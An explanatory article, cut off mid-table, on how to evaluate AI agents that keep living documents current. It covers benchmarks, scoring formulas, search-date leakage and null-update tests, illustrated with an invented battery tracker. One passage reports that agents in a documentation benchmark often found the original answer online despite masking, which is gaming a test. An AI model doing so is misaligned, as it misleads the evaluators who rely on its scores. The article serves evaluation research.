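# Evaluating AI agents that keep research and monitoring documents up to date

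## What these agents do and what has to be measured

A living document is a report that its authors revise repeatedly to keep it current, such as a review of the evidence on a drug, an encyclopedia article or a monthly market briefing. AI agents can now do this work. The usual starting point is a deep research agent, a language-model system that searches the web, reads sources and writes a cited report. Its job usually ends with that report. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, for example, describes a product in which the user states the outcome needed, reviews a research plan and receives a documented report. An agent that maintains a living document must also find out what has changed since the last version and revise the same text without damaging the parts that were right.

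### Origins in medicine and on Wikipedia

Medicine has the most explicit rules for this kind of upkeep. A systematic review gathers and weighs all the research on one clinical question, and it starts to go out of date when its authors stop searching. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such reviews, piloted "living" versions in 2017 and 2018. In the guidance that followed, Cochrane (2019) asks authors to search the core databases every month, to set a rule in advance for when to add new evidence, and to tell readers about evidence not yet included. Because these rules treat searching and revising as separate decisions, a team may search twelve times a year and publish a new version only when the evidence is likely to change the conclusions.

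Human teams have found it hard to keep living reviews up to date. Of the 25 Cochrane living reviews on COVID-19 examined in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, 13 never received an update, 8 received one and 4 received more. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* cites a broader survey of 76 living reviews, which had a median of two versions each. Among those with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update.

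Wikipedia has the same problem on a much larger scale. *FRUIT* (Logan, Passos and colleagues, 2021) reports that the English edition had 6.3 million articles and received 120 edits a minute, and that any edit can make a sentence in another article obsolete. *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018) adds that articles lag behind events, and that a citation does not mark how much of the surrounding text it covers. This makes any report with citations harder to check, because a paragraph with one footnote may rest only partly on its source.

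### The update as a task

Logan and colleagues built a test for language models from updates to Wikipedia articles. The model receives an article from one date and evidence written between then and a later date, and has to bring the article up to date as of the later date. It must change what the evidence contradicts, add what is new and important, and leave the rest alone. In about 80% of the updates in their data, the correct article used only some of the supplied evidence.

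A research agent has to find the evidence for itself. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, write the task as

Rₜ = F(q, Rₜ₋₁, Iₜ)

where q is the research question, Rₜ₋₁ is the previous version, Iₜ is the information available in the outside world at time t, and F is the whole research process. One such run is an update. A series of updates, each starting from the version that the last one produced, is a chain. Writing a fresh report each time drops one term:

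Rₜ = F(q, Iₜ)

Iₜ covers everything available at time t, including material the agent missed when it wrote the previous version. Logan and colleagues' test excludes such material because the model sees only evidence from the interval. In real updating, the agent may also find this older material, which makes any difference between two versions harder to interpret.

A report written from scratch has the advantage of not inheriting last month's mistakes or framing. *Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026) argues that wikis maintained by language models can become resistant to correction over time, as established entries gain protection and contrary evidence becomes easier to dismiss. The paper is a design proposal without experiments, so it makes the problem plausible but does not show how often it occurs. But a reader who follows a topic month by month needs to see what changed. If the agent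 reorganises and rewords everything at each run, the reader has to work that out by comparing the two versions.

Some commercial products already run research on a schedule. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes monitoring tasks that check for changes, notify the user of relevant ones and can use information from previous runs. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* lists recurring research on topics, competitors and industry news as a common use. The user writes the instructions once, sets the interval and can also choose the model and a working folder. Each run is a separate session.

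A schedule alone does not make a living document, however. If neither the instructions nor the saved files lead the agent to the previous version, it writes a new report on each scheduled run. An evaluator should therefore establish early what the agent receives as Rₜ₋₁: the full previous text, a summary of it, or nothing.

### A battery tracker, and the claims inside it

Suppose an agent maintains a monthly tracker of grid batteries, the large installations that store electricity for a power network, in one invented country. The government wants 1,500 megawatts (MW) in operation by the end of 2030. Version 1, dated January, contains this table of projects:

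| Project | Capacity (MW) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 400 | Operating |
| Birch | 350 | Operating |
| Cedar | 250 | Operating |
| Dogwood | 300 | Under construction |
| Elm | 500 | Planned |

The accompanying text lists a total of 1,000 MW in operation and a 60% probability of meeting the 2030 target. Much of that probability depends on Elm, because the other four projects total only 1,300 MW.

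To compare versions, an evaluator needs a unit smaller than the paragraph. The usual choice is the atomic claim, the smallest statement that someone can check on its own. The sentence "Cedar, a 250 MW battery that opened in 2024, is the third largest in operation" contains three atomic claims, which give Cedar's capacity, opening year and rank. When Dogwood, a larger battery, starts up, the rank becomes a stale claim, one that was true when written but no longer is. The other two claims remain true. A checker who marks whole sentences right or wrong must either overlook the stale rank or reject two true claims along with it.

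Version 1 has 40 atomic claims. Ten are in the table, which gives a capacity and a status for each project, and 30 are in the prose, including the capacity total. The 60% probability is separate from these. A grid operator's register can confirm that Cedar has 250 MW, but no source can confirm a probability in that way, so an evaluator has to judge whether the evidence justifies it.

Checking 40 claims against their sources by hand every month is slow, so most evaluations rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge receives the text, some criteria and sometimes a source, and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Judges make errors, so evaluators need to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones.

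### How evaluators grade a report written once

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. Experienced specialists wrote its 100 research tasks, which cover 22 fields and are half in English and half in Chinese. Its two scoring methods both use LLM judges.

RACE grades quality along four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. For each task the judge decides how much each dimension should count, averaging its answer over several attempts, and then writes detailed criteria with weights of their own. It scores the report on every criterion alongside a reference report on the same question. The weighted scores give a total S for each of the two, and the final grade is

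RACE = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

usually multiplied by 100. A grade of 50 means that the report matched the reference. The formula also compresses differences: a report that earns 7.6 where the reference earns 8 gets 48.7. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw a report alone tended to give everything high marks.

FACT checks citations. A judge extracts each statement that has a link, merges statements that cite the same page for the same fact, retrieves the page and decides whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these statements that are supported, calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks. Effective citations is the average number of supported statements per task. If 36 of the tracker's 40 claims have links and 33 are supported, its citation accuracy is 33/36, or about 92%, and it has 33 effective citations.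 The four claims without links don't affect either number.

An agent can produce more effective citations than another but cite less accurately. In the spring of 2025, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research averaged 111 effective citations at 81% accuracy, while Perplexity Deep Research averaged 31 at 90%. Newer systems have replaced these agents, so the scores are out of date, but the evaluation methods are still in use.

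This works fairly well for ranking one-off reports. On 50 of the Chinese tasks, with reports from four agents, RACE agreed with the experts' preference in 71% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another in 68%. The FACT judge matched human verdicts on 96% of supported statements and 92% of unsupported ones, in a sample of 100. But the reports came from competing agents and often differed a good deal, whereas two consecutive versions of a tracker may differ in only five claims out of 40. Automated scores may not agree as well with human judgments when the differences are that small.

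### What a single grade cannot reveal

If the February version of the tracker drops eight correct claims and adds eight new ones of equal interest, RACE may well give it the same grade as the previous version, since each is a decent report on the question. But a subscriber who relied on the dropped claims no longer has them, and scoring the February text alone cannot reveal that loss.

The results in Chen and Bao suggest that this is a practical problem. Using one set of open models on the DeepResearch Bench tasks, they compared reports written afresh for successive years with reports that were each updated from the previous one. Average RACE grades were nearly equal, at 48.75 for the fresh reports and 49.20 for the updated ones. They also measured how much wording each version shared with the one before, using ROUGE-L, an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. The fresh reports scored 0.17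 and the updated ones 0.68. Two methods with similar quality grades can therefore give a returning reader very different amounts of changed text. However, the fresh reports were a year apart, so their score of 0.17 reflects real change in the world as well as rewording and chance.

High overlap with the previous version isn't good in itself either, since an agent can get a perfect score by returning last month's text unchanged. Logan and colleagues found that a system updating Wikipedia articles could score well on whole-text overlap with the correct new version without making a single update. They switched to scoring only the sentences that should have changed, and a plain copy of the old article got zero on that measure.

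Citation checks can also miss contradictions within a document. FACT tests a statement against the page it cites. Suppose Dogwood opens in February and the agent updates the table, but a sentence near the end still puts the total at 1,000 MW and cites a January press release. That sentence passes because the press release supports it, even though it now contradicts the table.

### Four things to measure

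Consistency over time means that the agent keeps correct claims from one version to the next and updates every passage that a new fact affects. When Dogwood opens, the agent should update Dogwood's status in the table, the capacity total and Cedar's rank, and leave nearly everything else unchanged.

Source hygiene concerns the quality of the evidence behind a document. An agent that adds sources every month can accumulate dead links, pages that have changed since it read them, and news stories that all repeat one press release. Each addition may look harmless, but after a year the tracker may cite thirty pages and have only four usable, independent sources.

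Numerical accuracy is worth measuring separately because numbers in a document depend on one another. When an agent edits a row, it also has to edit the total and any percentage that uses the total. Logan and colleagues inspected their best model's output and found that half of the articles had correct, well-supported updates. Wrong numbers or dates were the most common kind of unsupported content. That model dates from 2021, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models, but they still have to keep dependent numbers consistent.

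The last thing to measure is stability of judgment. The tracker's 60% should fall if Elm loses its financing, rise if construction starts early, and stay the same in a month without relevant news. An update in which no relevant evidence has changed is a null update. It is a useful test because evaluators know in advance that none of the document's claims should change. A slide from 60% to 52% over several months of null updates is judgment drift, a change in a rating, probability or conclusion that new evidence does not justify.

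One mistake can count under several of these four, but they are still worth scoring separately because an agent can do well on one at the expense of another. For example, an agent that never edits anything will never damage a correct claim, but it will also let the document go out of date.

### Why two versions differ

A difference between versions is only the start of an inquiry, since it can arise in several ways that call for different verdicts.

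The facts that the tracker reports may have changed. If Dogwood opens and the total rises to 1,300 MW, an agent that doesn't update the tracker has made an error.

The agent may instead have found older evidence. Suppose that in February it finds a filing from the previous November that gives Birch's capacity as 330 MW, not 350. The agent deserves credit for correcting the figure, but it should label the change as a correction. Birch itself did not change in February, and without the label, a reader who plots the monthly totals would see a 20 MW fall that never happened. Chen and Bao's system partly separates these cases, because it re-reads its existing sources for changes and searches for new ones in a separate step. But a source that is new to the agent may be months old, so an evaluator also needs its publication date.

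The agent itself may have changed, because companies replace the models behind their products, often without notice. For this reason, Du and colleagues listed when they collected each commercial agent's reports. They could not confirm whether the agent that wrote their reference reports had changed during collection. Miteski likewise observes that after five years, a different model is doing the reasoning for a personal wiki, even if the pages look identical.

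An agent's scores can change a lot between studies even when the product name stays the same. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) rewrote the DeepResearch Bench tasks with longer, stricter instructions and scored agents again with RACE and FACT. Perplexity Deep Research's citation accuracy fell from 90% in the original study to 5% in this one, and Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research's fell from 81% to 57%. Their RACE grades changed by about two points or less. The team thinks the harder instructions are the likely cause. That is reasonable, but the products may also have changed between the studies, and the published scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations. An evaluator who changes the tracker's instructions halfway through a chain creates the same ambiguity.

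Finally, the run may have varied by chance. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and one different search early on can lead an agent to different pages and a different conclusion. Running the February update several times from the same January version, with the same model and evidence, gives a direct estimate of this variation. If the probabilities from those runs range from 50% to 65%, a move from 60% to 55% in the real chain means very little.

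The judge is also a model, so replacing it can change the scores even if the documents stay the same. Google retired Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepResearch Bench's original RACE judge, in June 2026, and the benchmark's official protocol now uses GPT-5.5. Chen and Bao list scores under the new judge for the Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity agents that are 0.8 to 1.1 points higher than those in the original study. That increase is about twice the gap between Chen and Bao's fresh and updated reports, so a chain could appear to improve only because the judge changed midway.

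## Setting up a series of updates to test on

To test an agent on repeated updates, an evaluator needs a starting document, new evidence for each update, and a way to know what the correct new version would contain. Four set-ups supply these. In a historical replay, the agent works through past updates and receives only what was public by each date. In a live run, it updates the document as events happen. An evaluator can also plant changes in a fixed collection of documents, or run null updates, in which nothing relevant has changed.

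| Set-up | What the evaluator compares the new version with | Main cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Records of past events, or edits that people made at the time | Restoring the web as it stood at each date | Performance without hindsight, unless the safeguards work |
| Live run | An expert's list of the month's changes | Time: twelve monthly updates take a year | How another agent would have handled the same evidence, unless the evaluator saves it |
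| Planted changes | A list written along with the documents | Writing realistic documents | Whether the agent finds new evidence on the open web |
| Null updates | The previous version | One agent run, with no answer key to write | Whether the agent notices real changes |

### A ten-year replay of research reports

Chen and Bao tested their updating agent with a historical replay. For each year from 2016 to 2025, they limited searches to pages published by 31 December of that year, using the end-date setting of Tavily, a commercial search service for AI agents. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench and from DeepConsult, a collection of business and consulting questions.

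They compared three ways of producing the report for a given year. The agent could write it afresh. It could make a single update, starting from a fresh report for the previous year. Or it could work in a long chain, where every update started from the agent's own updated version for the year before. One set of runs used open Qwen models throughout, and another put GPT-5 in charge of the research. The open models gave these averages on DeepResearch Bench:

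| | Fresh reports | Single updates | Long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (RACE) | 48.75 | 49.11 | 49.20 |
| Text overlap with previous version (ROUGE-L) | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Exact match of headings (F1) | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tokens per report (millions) | 3.78 | 2.96 | 2.52 |
| Searches per report | 45.2 | 18.6 | 17.9 |

Updating a report also preserved far more of the headings than writing a fresh one, and used up to a third fewer tokens. With GPT-5, the quality grades were again nearly equal, at 51.05, 51.07 and 51.25, but text overlap in the chain reached only 0.48. On DeepConsult, whose scale puts OpenAI's deep research agent at 5, the open models averaged 6.73 for fresh reports and 6.80 in the chain.

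A chain can use fewer tokens than single updates because the agent carries forward its saved copies, which hold the text of each source as it was when the agent read it, while an agent that starts from a fresh report has none. On DeepConsult, however, the open models searched less often in the chain but still used 2.81 million tokens per report, compared with 2.79 million in single updates.

Small errors could accumulate over a chain of updates and make the report worse, but the RACE grades show no sign of this. With the open models, the chain scored 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than the fresh reports in all ten years, and its lead did not shrink towards the end. However, RACE grades a report as a whole, and Chen and Bao had no list of the facts that changed each year, so an agent could carry an outdated figure through five updates with almost no effect on its score.

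They also varied the time between versions, using single updates and the open models. This table compares the updated reports with fresh ones:

| Time between versions | Tokens | Quality | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 31% fewer | 0.4% higher | 3.36 times as high |
| 1 year | 22% fewer | 0.7% higher | 3.35 times as high |
| 5 years | 3% fewer | 0.2% higher | 2.84 times as high |
| 10 years | 45% more | 1.6% lower | 1.95 times as high |

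Updating a ten-year-old report used 45% more tokens than writing a new one and gave a slightly worse result. Moving from yearly to monthly updates saved some tokens but barely affected quality or overlap. The monthly row is the closest match to the battery tracker, but it is based on five one-month steps that each started from a fresh report, so it doesn't show how well the twelfth monthly update in a row would go.

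### Why text overlap also rewards stale text

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. When both texts have the same length, the score is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the text. Suppose the tracker has 500 words and Dogwood's opening requires an agent to replace 15 of them. Compared with the old version, a perfect update scores 485/500, or 0.97, while an unchanged copy scores 1.00. The gap widens as more of the text needs to change.

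Chen and Bao may have encouraged stale text by instructing the agent to keep the existing outline, search for new developments, and not search again merely to reconfirm chapters whose sources had not changed. But a source can stay the same after the facts change, like the January press release that gives the total as 1,000 MW.

The agent also checked its old sources by fetching each page again and comparing it with the saved copy. In a replay, an ordinary fetch returns the page as it is on the day of the experiment, whatever year the agent is meant to be working in. So a step from 2018 to 2019 would show hardly any changed sources, however much had happened in 2019. Chen and Bao acknowledge that their search restriction cannot reproduce how a page changed over time. This limitation probably raises the overlap scores and lowers the costs.

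The interval results are consistent with this. A year brings much more news than a month, yet relative overlap was almost the same for both. But each figure is a ratio, so differences between the fresh reports could also have contributed. An evaluator has to know which claims should have changed and compare the versions claim by claim to tell good continuity from neglect.

### WINELL and the edits of Wikipedia's volunteers

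*WINELL* (Gangi Reddy, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent of the same name that suggests updates to Wikipedia articles. The agent receives an article as it stood on one date and may use only sources published between then and a later date. As an answer key, the researchers use the factual edits that Wikipedia's human editors made in the same period.

The agent first uses a language model to read the article and write down what kinds of facts belong in each section. It then searches the news repeatedly, extracts possible updates, and decides whether to ignore each one, add it, or replace existing text with it. Finally, a smaller model trained on past human edits rewrites the affected paragraph.

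For scoring, GPT-4o splits each human edit h into atomic facts. A fact counts as covered if at least one of the agent's edits entails it, meaning that the fact must be true if the edit is. For any set E of agent edits,

Score(h, E) = number of facts in h covered by E / number of facts in h

Soft coverage compares each of the n human edits with A, the set of all the agent's edits to the article in that period:

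C_soft = (1/n) × Σ Score(h, A)

Hard coverage counts only A_h, the agent's edits in the same section as the human edit:

C_hard = (1/n) × Σ Score(h, A_h)

Suppose a human editor adds three facts to the battery tracker's summary: Dogwood has opened, its capacity is 300 MW, and the total is now 1,300 MW. If an agent puts the total in the summary and the other two facts in a section on projects, its soft coverage is 100% and its hard coverage is 33%. Neither formula penalises an agent for adding a false statement or deleting a correct sentence, so both need to be paired with a measure of that damage.

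Gangi Reddy and colleagues first tested the editing model alone, on one past edit from each of more than 600 articles. The model received the old paragraph and a source text. Many original sources were missing or unreadable, so GPT-4o wrote plausible replacements. The best version, a small Llama model trained on human edits, included 91.7% of the key facts, along with 18.7% of the commentary that human editors had left out. GPT-4o included 91.3% of the key facts but 53.1% of the commentary. It changed 73 words per edit, compared with 50 for the Llama model.

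The end-to-end test was much harder because the agent had to find the news itself. It covered 45 popular pages in two-week periods throughout 2024 and used more than 1,400 factual human edits as the reference.

| | Hard coverage | Soft coverage | Edits in the same section as the human edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WINELL | 15.4% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| With a single search query | 9.5% | 21.5% | 19.6% |
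| With the sources that the human editors cited | 30.6% | 62.2% | 41.4% |

Repeated searching helped. Supplying the human editors' own sources nearly doubled soft coverage, so much of the shortfall came from failing to find the right pages. Even with those sources, the agent missed more than a third of the facts and often put the ones it included in a different section.

Five experienced Wikipedia editors reviewed 100 of the agent's suggestions, accepting 68 unchanged and 29 with revisions and rejecting 3, so these scores do not mean that two thirds of the suggestions were bad. Low coverage of a human reference is also common when agents write whole articles. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared articles written by deep research agents with recent Wikipedia articles that had passed an editorial review, and the best agent covered 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia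 articles.

### Human edits as an imperfect reference

Volunteers update articles when they have time. Gangi Reddy and colleagues found that editors of articles on public figures often cited sources that were months or years old. WINELL could use only news from the current two weeks, so it probably could not have made some of the human edits.

The method can lower an agent's score for being prompt. Suppose the agent adds a fact on 10 March and a human editor adds the same fact on 2 April. The agent gets no credit in March because no human edit matches. In the April test, it starts again from the human editors' version, which still lacks the fact, but it is no longer allowed to use the March article, so it can be marked as missing a fact it had already added.

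Editors also overlook things, so an agent's edit may be correct and useful even if no human made the same one. The researchers identified factual edits by their new citations, which excludes corrections that editors made without adding a source. An evaluator can reduce these problems by accepting matches with human edits made over the following few months and asking an expert to judge a sample of the unmatched suggestions.

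WINELL's test is a series of separate updates. Each period starts from the human editors' version, so an error in one period cannot affect the next. Human edits could also serve as a reference for a chain of updates, where the agent starts each period from its own previous version. But the agent's version would gradually diverge from the Wikipedia article, making it harder to match edits section by section.

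### How later information gets into a replay

An agent that replays an old update may know things that nobody knew at the time. This leakage can make the agent seem better at finding facts and making forecasts than it would have been, or lead it to include later events in an old version of the document. The best measurements of leakage come from forecasting, where researchers ask models questions whose outcomes are already known. They score the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

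A model may remember events that happened after the date of the update it is being tested on. An evaluator might tell it to use only what was known before that date, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this works poorly. The study gave nine models about 470 forecasting questions, some of which resolved before any of the models finished training and some after. The models did better on the older questions, whose answers they had probably seen. Telling them to ignore later knowledge closed 48% of that gap.

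The older questions may have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024. On questions whose answers neither model could know, they were about equal, with DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly worse. This makes memory a more likely explanation than easier questions.

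Reading the model's reasoning won't reliably reveal the problem. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 98% of the reasoning traces contained no reference to later events, but the advantage remained. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5. Asking the model to answer as of a past date cut its claims of knowing the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

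Another option is to search the web with a date filter, but these filters let through later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 forecasting questions, retrieving roughly 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo. A third of the pages contained information from after the cut-off. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. These percentages are approximate because an LLM judged the pages, and its verdicts exactly matched human labels in 76% of a sample.

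One leak came from a missile database that passed the filter with a 2017 date but listed launches up to 2023. An old article had a sidebar linking to current news, and another page gave a false date for its last update. A timeline of US–Iranian conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether one would break out by 2024. Leaks were more common for older cut-offs, affecting 46% of Google's pages for cut-offs in 2021 and 27% for those in 2025. A replay that goes back to 2016 is probably even more prone to leaks.

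Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested Tavily, the search service that Chen and Bao used, in *ForecastGym*. They recorded search results while 60 questions were still open, then repeated the searches after the answers were known. With Tavily's date filter on, the later results all but stated the outcome for 60% of questions, compared with 10% for the original results. For Exa, another search service, the figure was 92% with the filter and 90% without it. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.224 with Tavily's original results and 0.137 with the filtered later ones, so the leaks made it look much better at forecasting.

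These findings do not show how much leakage affected Chen and Bao's results. Forecasting questions are narrow enough that a single leaked page can answer one, whereas a long report depends on many pages. Leakage would help both their fresh and their updated reports, so the quality comparison between the two may be fairly sound, but the change in quality from 2016 to 2025 is harder to trust.

Even if a filter removed every later page, later events would still affect how the remaining pages rank. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022 prominently returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became famous only in 2023. A search for "June 18" did not. Similarly, an obscure planning notice for Dogwood may now rank near the top because the project later opened.

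### Safeguards for a replay

The simplest way to prevent a model from answering from memory is to test it only on events after its release, as Tao and colleagues do. Stated training cut-offs are less reliable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Llama-3.3-70B's factual accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its developer gives December 2023 as the cut-off. An error in this direction wouldn't let remembered events into the test. But using the release date leaves little history to test on, since a model released three months ago allows only three monthly updates.

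If the evaluator must use older events, testing the model without web access can show how much it already knows. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a set of difficult search questions, drops any question that most of the strongest models can answer without tools. In a similar check, *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro, without the internet, answered 74.3% of FreshQA, an older set of time-sensitive questions, but 20.5% of LIVENEWSBENCH's own questions about recent news. Some of those latter answers came from sensible guessing, so a test can still be fair if a model answers a few questions without web access.

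For search, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies a date filter, has a language model check the remaining results for later information, limits data tools to the cut-off date, and blocks websites that publish the answers. The language model can catch updated pages that pass the date filter. Blocking matters because agents find answers that are left accessible. In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 31% of runs in an early version of their software documentation test retrieved the original code change behind the task, even though they had masked the project's identity. They then cut off internet access. A Wikipedia replay should at least block the current article and copies of it.

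A dated snapshot of the web keeps out later information better than a publication-date filter does. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, used a snapshot and found later or undatable content in 3 of 300 sessions that searched research papers and 1 of 300 that searched code libraries. As a further check, a model using the snapshot forecast 150 past events and did about as well as the prediction market had at the time. With only a publication-date filter, the model beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score, which suggests that later information had helped it. The snapshot still slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent after the cut-off, so it did not solve the ranking problem.

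The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds older copies of many pages and can fill some gaps. However, *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that an agent gets an error when it follows a link to an unsaved page, and that the archive limits the rate of requests. The archive is therefore better for retrieving the past text of, say, thirty known sources than for letting an agent browse freely.

### Running live and keeping a recording

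A live run avoids most of these problems because information from the future doesn't exist yet and so can't leak. It also tests the whole task, including the search for new evidence. The difficulty is deciding what the agent should have found. An expert has to follow the subject and list each month's changes, ideally before reading the agent's update, since a confidently worded update can influence what the expert looks for.

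Automated tests based on fresh news avoid some of this work. Zhang and colleagues generate questions from recent articles for an estimated $700 per release and plan a new release every quarter. But they exclude questions whose answers may change, the questions that matter most for a living document. *EvoBrowseComp* plans only yearly renewals because suitable new facts are scarce and its questions are expensive to produce.

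A live run happens only once, so two agents that start in different months face different news. Tao and colleagues solve this by recording search results. Every two days for 14 days, they sent searches on 150 open questions to four search services and stored about 131,000 results. Any model could later read the same results in the same order, without access to anything newer. An evaluator who records results this way from the first day of a live run gradually builds a replay free of search leakage.

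An agent replayed from a recording can read only what the original searches returned. If a better agent would have searched for Elm's financing and the recording contains no such search, the replay cannot show the difference. The choice of search service also affects results. In Tao and colleagues' data, four out of five web addresses came from just one of the four services. Changing the service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the spread across four models on the same evidence was 0.027. Switching services halfway through a chain could therefore look like a change in the agent.

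### Planting changes in a fixed collection

An evaluator who plants a change knows the correct answer in advance. *EditPropBench* (2026) shows how to plant changes whose consequences spread through a document. A program generates scientific manuscripts from a set of linked facts and records which sentences depend on each fact. When the evaluator changes one fact, the program can list every passage that should change with it. The main collection has 122 test items, which require an average of 15.6 changes each. For the tracker, such a record would link Dogwood's status to the capacity total and Cedar's rank.

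Evaluators can also plant material in the sources. In *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, Martin and Van Durme (2026) start from a fixed document collection and build versions in which new sources extend, replace or contradict what a report contains. They distinguish a revision, which adds information about an unchanged world (such as an old filing about Birch), from an update, which reflects a change in the world (such as Dogwood opening).

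An evaluator who knows all the sources can also measure what an agent keeps and what it adds. In a related experiment, Martin and Van Durme revised English Wikipedia articles with facts from other language editions. Their method kept 95% of the original claims and added 89% of the available new ones. A baseline adapted from WINELL also kept 95% but added only 72%. An evaluator who gave only an overall quality grade could easily miss that difference.

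Fictional names and figures have another advantage, since a model can't have learned about a battery that doesn't exist. But the test is less realistic. Fifty tidy documents contain few of the duplicate stories, vague dates and broken pages that an agent meets on the web, so an agent that does well on them may still fail to find the right source in a live run.

### Testing what happens when nothing has changed

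Null updates, in which nothing relevant has happened since the last version, take little work to set up but can be hard to score in a live run. The evaluator can rarely be sure that nothing relevant happened, and the agent may be right to change a claim because it was already wrong. With a fixed collection of documents, the evaluator can check both. If the starting version is correct and the new documents contain nothing relevant, every changed claim is an error.

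The new documents should still look worth adding. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) tests the stored memory of AI agents by adding a true but unrelated fact and then repeating an earlier question, whose answer should stay the same. For the tracker, the equivalent could be a battery opening abroad or a second newspaper's report of something already in the document. Search results also change in quiet periods. In Tao and colleagues' recordings, 71% of the addresses at the second collection were new, only two days after the first. An agent will therefore nearly always have something new to read, and must be able to conclude that none of it matters.

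Agents do not always leave a document alone when it needs no update. Liu and colleagues gave seven agents software changes and problem reports and asked them to update the user documentation only if necessary. In 35 of the 117 final test items, the correct response was to do nothing. Agents left the text alone in between 28.6% (GPT-5.5) and 85.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) of these items. Each item involved only a single update, but the decision closely resembles the one that a monthly tracker requires.

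The same results show why null updates cannot stand alone. GPT-5.5 made a change in 96.3% of the cases that needed one, and Claude Opus 4.8 in only 79.3%. Liu and colleagues combine D, the quality of the necessary updates, with N, the share of unnecessary updates that the agent avoided:

C = 2DN / (D + N)

An agent that never edits has D = 0 and so scores 0, however many null updates it passes. GPT-5.5 scored 34.0, with a D of 42.0 and an N of 28.6. Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower D of 27.1 but scored higher, at 41.2, because its N was 85.7.

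### A mix for the battery tracker

The evaluator of the battery tracker could begin with a six-month planted chain. It starts from a correct Version 1 and a folder of sources that support it, and each month brings new documents:

| Update | New documents | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grid operator's notice that Dogwood has opened | Change Dogwood's status, raise the total to 1,300 MW and move Cedar to fourth |
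| March | A battery opening abroad and a late story about Dogwood | Change no claims |
| April | A filing from the previous November that gives Birch 330 MW | Correct Birch's capacity and lower the total to 1,280 MW, labelling both as corrections |
| May | General articles about electricity storage | Change no claims |
| June | News that Elm has lost its financing | Report it and lower the 60% probability |
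| July | Two credible sources that disagree about Cedar's capacity | Report the disagreement |

The evaluator should run each update twice, starting once from the agent's own previous version and once from a correct version for the same month. Using only the agent's version makes the March result ambiguous, because an agent that missed Dogwood in February should add it in March, and the update is then no longer null. Comparing the two runs also shows how much damage earlier errors cause. Chen and Bao's long chains and single updates were meant to show this for overall quality.

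Five repetitions of six updates from two starting points make 60 runs. At about 2.5 million tokens per run, the average in Chen and Bao's long chains with open models, they would use 150 million. A small, fixed collection should need fewer because the agent has less to read.

A live run should start at the same time, because it cannot be sped up. Each month the agent updates a second copy of the tracker from the open web, and the evaluator saves every search result and page the agent reads. An expert keeps a dated list of real changes. After six months, the evaluator can compare other agents by replaying the saved material to them. If an agent's underlying model came out during those months, the evaluator should test that agent only on the updates after the model's release.

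Replaying earlier years has a smaller role in the evaluation. It can reveal practical faults, such as an agent losing its table after several updates, and help estimate how many known events the agent can find under favourable conditions. The evaluator should count every claim in a replayed version that depends on a later event, and treat that count as a minimum, because the agent's memory of later events can affect a forecast without showing in the text. For the same reason, the evaluator should score the tracker's probability of meeting the 2030 target only in the planted chain and the live run.

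## Comparing one version with the next

When an agent produces a new version, the evaluator must determine which claims changed and whether they should have. An ordinary text comparison marks every changed word, so it flags a harmless rewording the same way as a wrong capacity figure. Comparing atomic claims avoids this, but only if the evaluator knows which claims the month's events affect. The evaluator can identify those claims from the planted changes or, in a live run, from the expert's record.

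### Sorting claims by outcome

The evaluator first splits both versions into atomic claims. A language model can do this if its instructions require every claim to make sense alone, so that "It opened in 2024" becomes "Cedar opened in 2024". The next step is to match each old claim with the new claim about the same thing, wherever it now stands in the document. Matching goes by subject and property, whatever the value, so "Dogwood is under construction" matches "Dogwood is operating". Each claim then falls under one of seven outcomes:

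| Outcome | Should the claim change? | What the new version contains |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | The same claim, perhaps in other words |
| Wrongly altered | No | A claim with a different meaning |
| Dropped | No | Nothing that matches |
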